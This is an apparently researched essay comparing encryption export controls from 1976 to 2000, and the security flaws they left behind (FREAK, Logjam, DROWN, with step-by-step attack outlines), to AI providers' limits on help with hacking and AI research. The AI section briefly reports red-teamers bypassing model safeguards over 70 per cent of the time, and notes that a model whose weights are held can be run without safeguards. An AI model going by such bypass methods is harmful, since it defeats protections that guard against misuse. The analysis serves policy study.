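# What Encryption and Intrusion-Software Export Controls Teach About Limiting AI Help with AI Research and Hacking

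## Export controls, dual-use software and restricted AI assistance

Export controls are laws that require government permission to transfer certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or people. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. The United States began using them to restrict encryption in the 1970s, and in 2013 about forty states agreed to apply them to software for breaking into devices. Companies that run advanced AI models, and more recently governments, have limited the help those models give to people who probe computers for weaknesses or build new AI systems.

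All of these restrictions raise the question of whether a rule can deny help to attackers, or to reckless AI developers, without also denying it to defenders (the people who find, report, fix or respond to security flaws) and to ordinary researchers. This is difficult because both sides want the same help. For example, a program that breaks into a server is useful to a thief, but a hired tester also needs it to show the owner that the server is vulnerable.

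### How an export control works

The United States splits export controls between two sets of rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items.

Under BIS's *Part 734*, the dual-use rules cover everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some foreign products with American content. Many foreign products are covered once controlled American content exceeds 25 per cent of their value, or 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted destinations. Foreign encryption technology is covered if it incorporates any amount of controlled American encryption technology. A covered item needs a licence only if another part of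 the rules requires one, which can happen in roughly two ways.

One is the control list, a published list of items that need a licence, each defined by technical features. For hardware, these can be physical measurements that an inspector can check. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), the founding text of the main international group in this area, defines weapons the same way for the arms sales that members report to each other. It defines a battle tank as an armoured vehicle of at least 16.5 tonnes with a main gun of at least 75 millimetres. In 2002 the members lowered the threshold for warships from 750 tonnes to 150. Software has fewer measurable features (the length of an encryption key is one), so a definition often has to describe what a program does or what somebody made it for, and people can dispute both.

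The other way is an end-use or end-user control, which looks at what an item is for or who will receive it. BIS's *Part 744* prohibits unauthorised exports to defined nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons activities. The BIS Entity List names people and addresses that officials reasonably believe to be involved in activities against US security or foreign policy, or to pose a significant risk of becoming involved. These controls need no technical definition of the item, but the exporter has to know something about the buyer. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the standard international version as covering weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, plus military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. That version would not cover sales to a criminal gang that breaks into hospital computers.

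Export law also distinguishes "software", meaning programs, from "technology", meaning knowledge. *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's export-control office (DTSA), reproduces the US definition of technology, which covers information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. The information can take any form, including a drawing, a manual or a conversation.

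Two qualifying phrases keep controls on software and technology from covering most of engineering. As SIPRI explains, a control applies to software if a list entry names it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using a listed item. A control applies to technology only if the technology is "required" to achieve the performance or function that put the item on the list. Applying this test to AI, Brockmann concludes that a basic machine-learning algorithm, though it makes training a model possible, usually would not count as "required" even where the finished model is controlled, because the algorithm has so many other applications. Some states interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others, so the same program may need a licence in one country but not in another.

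The international wording, as Global Affairs Canada publishes it, keeps "required" technology under control even when it also applies to uncontrolled products. A researcher therefore cannot escape the rule merely by pointing to an innocent use of the same knowledge.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export, and it covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, showing someone the material or telling them about it counts as a release, so an engineer in California who shows a visiting foreign colleague a page of controlled source code on a screen has exported it. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens and permanent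 residents, as BIS's *Deemed exports* notes, but it generally does apply to students and employees on temporary visas.

Exporters have two kinds of relief from these controls. One is the licence exception, which BIS defines as a standing authorisation to export a listed item under stated conditions without applying for a licence. One such exception, ENC, covers encryption products. The item stays on the list, and the exporter must meet the conditions and be able to show that it has.

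Publication takes material out of the rules altogether. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Sending a manuscript to a journal's editors also counts if the author means to publish it. The rules also exclude fundamental research, which BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. These exclusions protect open work well, but they give less protection to someone who has found a security flaw and wants to tell only the manufacturer, because a private warning isn't available to the public.

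Publishing a file does not always free it from export controls. Encryption software that anyone can download stays under the rules unless it meets extra conditions. BIS explains in a note that the rules cover encryption source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. Files that a machine can use to produce a firearm also stay controlled after someone posts them online. Each of these controlled files can be turned into a working product with little extra work.

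### What the Wassenaar Arrangement can bind states to do

National control lists draw heavily on shared international ones. The most important source for dual-use items is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996. It had 42 participating states, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and nearly all European Union countries, but not China or Israel.

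Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree to control every item on two common lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods and technologies, and to tell each other about certain refusals. Its founding text leaves almost everything else to each government, and the decision to approve a particular export is each state's "sole responsibility". One member may approve a sale that another has refused. It is only supposed to inform the others within 60 days if the export is essentially identical to one that a fellow member has refused in the past three years.

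The WTO describes the Wassenaar group's decisions as "politically binding", meaning they are promises between governments. Exporters have no duty under them until a state writes the item into its own law, which takes time. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, September 2026) reported that the European Commission had brought the EU list into line with decisions from 2025. The Wassenaar members had held their plenary meeting about nine months earlier, in the first week of December 2025.

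Decisions also need consensus, so one member can block any of them. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Russia as blocking new controls on emerging technologies. This held up the EU's own list, because EU law gives the Commission little room to add items alone. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports the same veto and says that a growing number of states, and the EU, responded by adopting the blocked controls on their own. The group still agreed in 2025 to revise its entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and to drop some temperature sensors, but these items are fairly uncontentious. Correcting a bad definition also requires every member's agreement.

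### How AI companies restrict help

People usually use a leading AI model over the internet, while the company keeps the model's weights on its own machines. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. As long as the company keeps the weights to itself, every request and answer passes through its systems, and it can intervene at several points.

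Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on sample requests, including some it should decline, and reinforces the preferred answers. This produces a tendency rather than a firm rule, so the model may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, or comply with a harmful request that someone has phrased cleverly.

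A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as risky. The company decides which subjects it should catch and how suspicious an exchange must look to be blocked. A stricter setting stops more attackers but also more defenders. Better classifiers improve this trade-off, but when an attacker and a defender type the same words, no setting can tell them apart by the words alone.

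With fallback, the company sends a blocked request to a less capable model, so a user who was wrongly blocked gets a weaker answer instead of none. A trusted access programme instead gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. It is the nearest thing an AI company has to an end-user control, and it depends on the same kind of knowledge about the person asking. An employee of a known security firm can provide that information fairly easily, but a student or an unpaid volunteer may have no credentials to show.

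Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* calls the usual safeguards porous and cites research in which professional red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, got past them more than 70 per cent of the time. Those testers were skilled and persistent, so the safeguards may still stop casual misuse. They may also improve from one model to the next. But anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards.

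Offensive security, which means finding flaws in software and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws to break into a system or take control of it), is the obvious place to use these tools. A model that does this well could give an unskilled criminal an expert's abilities. It could also let a technician at a small hospital test the hospital's own network, and the criminal and the technician would very often ask for the same exploit.

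The other main case is automated AI research, which means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better ones. Some people want to limit this because models that speed up the development of their successors could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards. They worry most about developers who would use the faster methods without doing the tests. But the work is mostly programming, statistics and running experiments, and it looks much the same when a university group or a safety researcher does it. Both cases had led to actual restrictions by the end of 2026. A US export order of June 2026 covered two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic itself limited the help its models give with building large language models.

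### Four questions for each episode

The fights over encryption, intrusion software and AI models differ in their details, but it is possible to put the same questions to each.

- What did the definition cover? A rule applies to whatever its words describe, which may be much more than its drafters had in mind. "Specially designed" and "required" were meant to keep controls narrow, and whether they do depends on who reads them.
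- Who was exempt? An exemption for published work helps academics and does little for someone who reports flaws in private. An exemption for vetted users helps those whom the vetting process can recognise.
- Could the item be had elsewhere? Export lawyers call this foreign availability. Just Security points out that the US rules let BIS remove or change a control when comparable items exist abroad, though only item by item. If attackers can download an equivalent tool from a country outside the control, the rule mainly restrains those who obey it.
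- Who bore the cost? Applying for licences takes money and legal advice, which a large firm has and a lone researcher may not. SIPRI adds that some companies and researchers may not even realise that they are exporters. Transfers of software and knowledge are also hard for authorities to see, so enforcement leans on audits and digital forensics, and much depends on people controlling themselves.

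The answers affect one another. A broad definition does less damage with good exemptions, and a narrow one achieves little if the tool is freely available abroad.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Under an export rule, the authority decides before a transfer, usually for the item as a whole, and has little say afterwards in what the recipient does with it. An AI provider can instead judge each request in light of the earlier conversation. It can explain a flaw without writing the exploit, adjust its classifier later, or close an account. A control that failed for exports because a list entry could not distinguish a defender's copy of a tool from an attacker's would not necessarily fail in the same way when applied to AI assistance.

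The value of this advantage depends on what the provider can know, and Just Security gives reasons to doubt that it can know enough. Under export law, the same information may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. But users can falsify their location and hide their identity. Deciding whether a piece of technical information is controlled can also take an expert hours, while a model has to answer in seconds.

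The article also argues that the two systems already overlap, because a model's answer can be controlled information. In that case, it says, the model's provider is probably the exporter and is liable even if the user tricked the model. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, put straightforward questions to models from four leading US developers, and each model produced information in at least one weapons category that would likely count as controlled technical data. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. If its legal reading is right, a provider that judges requests individually is also deciding each time whether to make an export.

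## Encryption as a controlled weapon, 1976 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, governments and armed forces were almost its only users. Then computers began to exchange bank transfers and business records over telephone lines, and civilians needed encryption too.

Two developments brought cryptography into the open. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published "New Directions in Cryptography", which explained public-key cryptography (van Oorschot, *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*). The method lets two people who have never met agree on a secret over a line that others are tapping. A year later the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which grew out of work at IBM, to protect its sensitive but unclassified data. Banks and other businesses came to rely on it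 too.

Both developments worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and reads foreign communications for the US government. A State Department official, quoted by Judge Betty Fletcher in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), explained that encryption helps foreign targets hide information that the United States wants. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) adds a less obvious reason. Interception equipment must decide within a fraction of a second whether to record a message. Encryption itself marks a message as interesting when few people use it, but once many people encrypt, even weakly, the recordings fill the interceptor's disks. NSA therefore had reason to fear ordinary people using mediocre encryption every day, as well as an enemy with an unbreakable cipher.

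### From research to products

NSA first tried to restrain the research. *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (National Research Council, 1996) describes several attempts. An NSA employee unofficially warned the engineers' institute IEEE that a talk by Hellman's group at Stanford could break export law. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, and later lifted the order.

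At NSA's request, the American Council on Education then set up a study group. NSA hoped it would recommend legal limits on publication, according to Diffie and Landau, but the group proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to NSA before publishing. These voluntary reviews began in 1980. NSA asked for few changes, and the National Research Council saw no lasting harm to academic work.

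Diffie and Landau, who both opposed the controls, argue that officials soon realised they could still control what companies sold. Export law was the obvious instrument, since encryption was already on the munitions list that the State Department administers. The entry covered systems, components and software with "the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". It set no minimum strength and did not distinguish between users, so a word processor that could encrypt a file fell under the same entry as a military cipher machine. Officials even interpreted the entry to cover products that contained no encryption, if the maker had included an interface for customers to add it.

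The choice of list mattered a great deal. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) compares the two regimes. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide on a dual-use export and had to consider whether foreign suppliers offered something equivalent. The State Department had no deadline for munitions, could ignore foreign availability, and often gave no reasons for a refusal. Its licences also named the final customer, but software companies sold through resellers, who might not know their customers' names or might not want to share them.

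Exemptions softened this, though less than they appeared to. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions, because officials accepted that the world's payment systems needed it. Products that only checked a user's identity could go to the easier Commerce list. Kerberos, a program for checking identities on a network, should have been a good candidate, but it could also encrypt messages. To comply with the rules, most sites that distributed it removed all the cryptographic code, including the part the identity check needed. As far as the council's committee knew, nobody had obtained a formal decision on whether a version that only checked identities would qualify.

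### Key length as the dividing line

Officials needed a way to allow exports of ordinary encryption products while restricting strong ones. Diffie and Landau compare the officials' approach to sorting guns by calibre, with small arms for civilians and artillery for armies. But an encryption system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message.

Key length at least gave them a number they could check. If an encryption system has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. In 1992 NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two of the company's algorithms with keys of no more than 40 bits would get quick approval.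 Encryption that companies weakened this way for export became known as export-grade.

The National Research Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that it pleased either side. In 1992 a personal computer could find a 40-bit key in about a month by trying every possibility. Companies need to keep product plans secret for longer than that, and personnel records for longer still. But if even a few per cent of the world's messages had been encrypted this way, NSA's ability to sort messages would have suffered badly.

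Public demonstrations soon undermined any confidence users had in exportable encryption. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took up a challenge to decrypt an order form sent to Netscape's online shop in its exportable "secure" mode. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the key in eight days, after trying slightly more than half the possible keys. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all.

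DES has a 56-bit key, which takes 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, times as much work to search for as a 40-bit key. At the speed of the student's computer, trying every key would have taken about 2,700 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with custom hardware that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the US government relaxed its rules for products with keys of up to 56 bits. Diffie and Landau call this "too little, too late". Customers abroad had come to expect 128-bit keys, which seemed to cost no more to build or run.

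A number in a regulation stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, and computing-power thresholds for AI models have the same weakness. Many outsiders also distrusted the key-length limit because they assumed that NSA would approve only what it could break. To them, approval showed that a product was weak. The committee pointed out that, by this reasoning, officials and users could never agree on any limit.

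### Weak encryption at home

No US law limited the encryption that Americans could use at home, but export controls still weakened it, because the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of each product. A second version was fairly cheap to write but not to market and support, and foreign customers would realize that they were getting the inferior one.

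Netscape offered two versions of its web browser. The version anyone could download had 40-bit encryption, and the boxed version sold in the United States and Canada supported 128-bit keys. Far more Americans used the download. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that American customers could replace, but the committee expected many of them not to replace it. Some software kept its weak modes long after the rules changed, and researchers later found ways to attack those modes.

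Defenders also lost protection more directly. One multinational told the committee about a break-in at a customer-support office in China, where intruders apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have reduced the damage, but the rules made that difficult because the site belonged to a Chinese company and the informal exemption covered only firms under American control. Another company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had called approval a formality. Small firms had no lawyers to handle such a process, and the committee thought they were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

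The government's other plan was to permit strong encryption and keep a copy of the key. In April 1993 the White House announced what became known as the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Federal agencies would hold its 80-bit keys in escrow and could use them to decrypt calls. Almost every written comment opposed the proposal, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Few people bought the device. Officials kept returning to the idea. In 1996 they offered to let companies export DES fairly freely for two years if they promised to build in "key recovery", which was largely the same scheme.

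### PGP and the printed page

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no earlier experience in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. After the program appeared on the internet, federal prosecutors began a criminal investigation of him, and a grand jury in San Jose spent more than a year on the case.

Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners read easily, so that a buyer abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. The government did not challenge the book. The grand jury dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect the book was the reason, since a prosecutor would have had to explain why Zimmermann's file was a weapon when bookshops sold the same text. Their suspicion is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence.

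The exemption for printed code became official in 1996. But the government reserved the right to restrict pages that a machine could scan easily, so publishers could not be entirely sure they were safe.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Phil Karn, a network engineer, set out to show that the export rules treated code on paper and code on disk differently. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

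Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the State Department puts on the munitions list. On the constitutional claim, he assumed without deciding that source code counts as speech, but still upheld the control. He reasoned that the government was restricting the disk because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, regardless of the ideas it expressed, and that courts judge such rules less strictly than censorship of ideas. Karn argued that people abroad could already get the same ciphers, but Richey refused to consider this because he regarded the danger from spreading encryption as a foreign-policy judgement for the President. He also found it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

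The rules changed while Karn was appealing, and the case went back to the lower court, where a new judge was more receptive. In *Good news in my crypto case*, Karn (1999) announced that he had won a hearing and the right to demand evidence from the government. A year later, the January 2000 rule allowed his disk to be exported, and he let the court dismiss the case as moot. He wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, "For all practical purposes I got everything I wanted."

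Daniel Bernstein's challenge went further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote a short program called Snuffle. Export law controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint of fixed length. Bernstein used Snuffle to show how to build an encryption system around a hash function, and to make the political point that the distinction therefore made little sense. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, his plain-English instructions and even his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

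Bernstein sued in 1995 and won repeatedly in the district court. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with him. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules were therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking, which American courts treat as the most serious limit on free speech. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply if they referred an application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

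Fletcher stressed that her decision was narrow and that much software expresses nothing. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code so they can encrypt things, and very few want to read it. He took the exemption for printed code as evidence that the government was trying to control what the code does. Judge Bright joined Fletcher but saw some merit in Nelson's argument, and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

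The Department of Justice petitioned for a rehearing in June 1999, arguing among other things that the court could separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products. That September, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), Chief Judge Hug ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The rehearing did not take place because the new rule came out first, and the case returned to the district court. At a hearing there in October 2002, a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce several parts of the regulations then in force. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a post on a legal blog, the judge relied on those promises and dismissed the case without deciding whether the regulations were constitutional.

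The court withdrew its Bernstein opinion, so the opinion is not binding precedent, though people often forget this. For example, *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), a blog post by the security firm LMG Security, lists Bernstein as the case that "established software source code as protected speech".

The appeal ruling that survived came in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export the printed chapter of his textbook freely, but not an electronic copy containing the controlled code. A district judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code is essentially functional.

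In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. He did not strike down the export controls. He wrote that national security can outweigh the protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would actually reduce it, and he sent the case back for the lower court to apply that test to the January 2000 rule. Junger won a ruling that the government must justify such controls with evidence, which Karn had not won from Richey, but no appeal court ever decided whether the evidence was good enough.

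### What the evidence showed in 1996

While these cases moved through the courts, a National Research Council panel was conducting an independent study of encryption policy at Congress's request. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances, and many had served in government. Opponents of the controls expected the panel to back the administration, but it concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages, and recommended letting companies export DES products easily.

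The panel still took the government's case seriously. Senior intelligence officials told it that they expected encryption to weaken their intelligence gathering in the long run, whatever they did. They wanted to delay that loss, and licensing also gave them an early look at what companies were building. On this view, the policy fails only when encryption becomes so common and convenient that most targets use it without thinking, so the existence of a foreign cipher does not prove that it has failed.

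By that standard the controls had achieved something. American companies made more than half of the world's information-technology sales, and very few foreign companies had built encryption into general-purpose products. A study by the Commerce Department and NSA in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide by more than a trivial amount. The FBI told the Council's panel that the controls might well have slowed its use inside the United States too. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, judge that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years.

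It is uncertain how much of the delay the rules caused. Americans faced no legal limit on using encryption, but most did not use it either, so the panel suspected that lack of interest in security was part of the cause. The major powers also designed their own ciphers, which American export rules could not restrict. Diffie and Landau's forty years include a long period when almost no civilians wanted encryption, which made it easy to hold back.

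Critics relied heavily on a count by Trusted Information Systems, an American company that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by the end of March 1996. That figure included American products. In an earlier briefing to the panel, the company had identified 450 foreign ones. It had brochures for the products but physical copies of fewer than a tenth. The panel read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found alarming mistakes. One British product accepted a one-character key, and a manual for another foreign product suggested a made-up word such as "billbum" as the key for someone called Bill. American products were not reliably better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography had opened the "protected" files of four out of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

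The estimates of lost sales came from trade associations whose members sold the affected products. They differ so much partly because they measure different things.

| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by the National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance | American companies' revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
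| Computer Systems Policy Project | Possible yearly exposure in 2000, encryption products | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Possible yearly exposure in 2000, associated computer systems | $30–60 billion |

National security officials thought the industry's figures were far too high. The panel could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A foreign customer who never invites an American company to bid may want to avoid export paperwork or may dislike the price, and nobody records the reason. It is also unclear what to count when a company loses the sale of a large office system over one missing feature. The panel accepted only the bottom of the range, a few hundred million dollars a year, and expected that figure to grow.

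### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. This changed less than it seemed to. State Department officials moved to Commerce to run the new system, and the Justice Department gained a role in it. The dual-use rules normally exempt published software and fundamental research and consider whether a product is available abroad, but the new regulations denied encryption software all of this relief. Posting such code on a website that foreigners could reach still counted as an export.

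Further concessions came piecemeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes easier terms in 1996 for financial institutions and for products with key recovery. The 1998 relaxation also allowed stronger encryption for foreign subsidiaries of American companies, insurers and some other users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that restrictions remained on many products for individuals and noncommercial groups, such as end-to-end email encryption. Each new exemption went to a type of customer that officials could recognise, which left out activists and volunteer developers.

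Vice President Al Gore announced a major relaxation of the export controls on 16 September 1999, and the new rule took effect on 14 January 2000. It removed most restrictions based on key length. Companies could export "retail" products, those with wide sales and little customisation, after a one-time review that officials were supposed to finish within 30 days. Anyone could post open source code online after notifying the government. The rule kept tighter limits on sales to foreign governments and on products that protect large communications networks, which were NSA's main targets. Diffie and Landau call it a clever compromise between business and the intelligence agencies.

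Why the government gave way is disputed. The argument that pressure from the courts was the cause rests mostly on timing. Clinton ordered the 1996 transfer shortly before a ruling in Bernstein's favour on 9 December, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) noted, and Gore spoke four months after Fletcher's opinion. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* argues that the government deliberately softened the rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. That fits the special terms for source code well, but it does not explain why the government also freed compiled commercial products. Bernstein's victory had not clearly covered those, and Justice Department lawyers were arguing that it need not.

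Commercial pressure explains more of the decision to loosen the controls. In 1999 a bill to loosen them had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to a floor vote when the administration announced similar changes of its own. By acting first, the administration kept the power to write the details, which a statute would have taken away. Vice President Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. The armed forces also hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies would not build strong security into products they could not export.

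Foreign supply, the explanation people now repeat most often, mattered mainly because it gave American companies an argument to take to Congress. In a 2026 commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Michael Aaron Cody writes that the 1996 transfer came once it was clear that "published mathematics simply could not be contained". But the mathematics had been public for twenty years by then, and the government went on requiring licences and defending them in court for three years after the transfer. Open-source software was a more serious problem for the controls, since programmers abroad could add strong encryption to an American operating system exported without any.

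Foreign governments had a clearer influence on American policy. In 1998 the United States persuaded the Wassenaar members to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. Then evidence spread in Europe that an American-led interception network, ECHELON, was monitoring commercial communications, and European governments lost interest in helping to keep encryption weak. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end its controls on encryption exports among its members and to close trading partners. This again put American companies at a disadvantage under a five-month-old US rule, and on 17 July the Clinton administration dropped its licence requirement for the same countries.

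## Security flaws left by export-grade encryption, 2000 to 2016

The January 2000 rule let American companies sell strong encryption abroad, but it did not remove weak encryption from software already in use. In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, each of which exploited a different kind of leftover export-grade encryption to break connections to well-known websites. The researchers also scanned the internet for exposed servers, so this harm is much better measured than the lost sales of the 1990s.

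### How the weak ciphers stayed in use

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol encrypts traffic to websites whose addresses begin with "https". Netscape designed its predecessor, SSL, in the early 1990s, when exported software could use RSA keys of at most 512 bits. American servers had to communicate with browsers that used strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Attack of the week* (2015) that SSL's designers therefore made the browser and server negotiate. The browser sends a list of the ciphers it supports, and the server chooses one that both can use.

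After 2000 the weak ciphers seemed harmless because browsers and servers negotiated which cipher to use. TLS 1.1 dropped the weak ones and the main browsers stopped offering them, but many servers kept them so that old browsers could still connect. A browser that accepts only strong ciphers should be safe whatever else the server supports, but *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) points out that this depends on the software handling all the options correctly, which is surprisingly hard to do.

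### FREAK

Beurdouche and colleagues tested eight TLS programs by sending them messages in the wrong order and found serious flaws in six. Some programs, including ones used by Apple devices and Android phones, accepted an export-grade RSA key they had not requested.

An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who can factor the number can work out the private key. An attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a server can use the flaw as follows:

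1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption, and the attacker changes the request to export RSA.
2. The server sends back a 512-bit key with its genuine signature, and the faulty browser accepts it.
3. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and uses the private key to recover the secret that the browser sends next.
4. The attacker can now read and alter everything that passes between the two.

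Factoring an export key took hours, which is too long for one connection. But many servers created one export key at startup and reused it until they restarted, often days later, so an attacker could factor the key once and use it many times. According to Green, Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania factored such keys in about 7.5 hours each, for $104 of rented computing. Researchers first factored an RSA number of this size in 1999, before the export limit ended.

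On 3 March 2015, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan found that 36.7 per cent of servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA. Exposed sites included those of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA. The researchers used an altered version of the NSA's public website in their demonstration.

Most of the exposed servers seemed to belong to content delivery networks, companies that host copies of other organisations' websites. These companies could fix many servers at once, and the exposed share soon fell to 6.5 per cent. Among the million most popular domain names, though, it fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. A week after the announcement, the list of exposed sites still included the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal government's jobs site.

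### Logjam

Logjam was an attack on the export-grade version of Diffie-Hellman, the 1976 method of agreeing on a secret. The browser and the server share a prime number *p* and another number *g*. The browser picks a secret *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p* (the remainder when *gᵃ* is divided by *p*), and the server picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Both can then calculate the shared secret, *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*. To calculate it, an eavesdropper would first have to work out *a* or *b*, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. Export rules had limited *p* to 512 bits.

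This time the flaw was in the design of TLS. The server signs its prime and its *gᵇ*, but not the name of the cipher. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can therefore request export-grade Diffie-Hellman from the server and present the reply to the browser as ordinary Diffie-Hellman. The browser proceeds as if the server had chosen a small prime. Browsers could have refused such primes, and the main ones began to do so after the researchers reported the attack.

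Most of the work of finding a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime *p*, so an attacker can do it in advance. Of the popular sites that allowed export-grade Diffie-Hellman, 92 per cent used one of two primes, because these came as defaults with common server software. The researchers spent a week on each prime, using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for the early stages. After that, breaking a connection took a median of 70 seconds. Browsers often give up sooner, but the researchers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it harmless warnings that reset its timer.

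Scans in March 2015 found that about 45,100 secure sites were open to the attack, or 8.4 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains. If an attacker only listened and did not tamper with the negotiation, 512-bit Diffie-Hellman exposed typical connections to only 118 sites. Almost no modern browser used the weak cipher unless an attacker forced it to, and nearly all of the danger came from servers that still accepted it.

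### DROWN

The DROWN attack exploited 40-bit export ciphers in SSLv2, an early predecessor of TLS. SSLv2 had a successor by 1996, and hardly any browser still used it, but many operators left it switched on because they saw no risk in an unused option. Their servers often used the same RSA key for SSLv2 and modern TLS, and *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed how to attack TLS through SSLv2.

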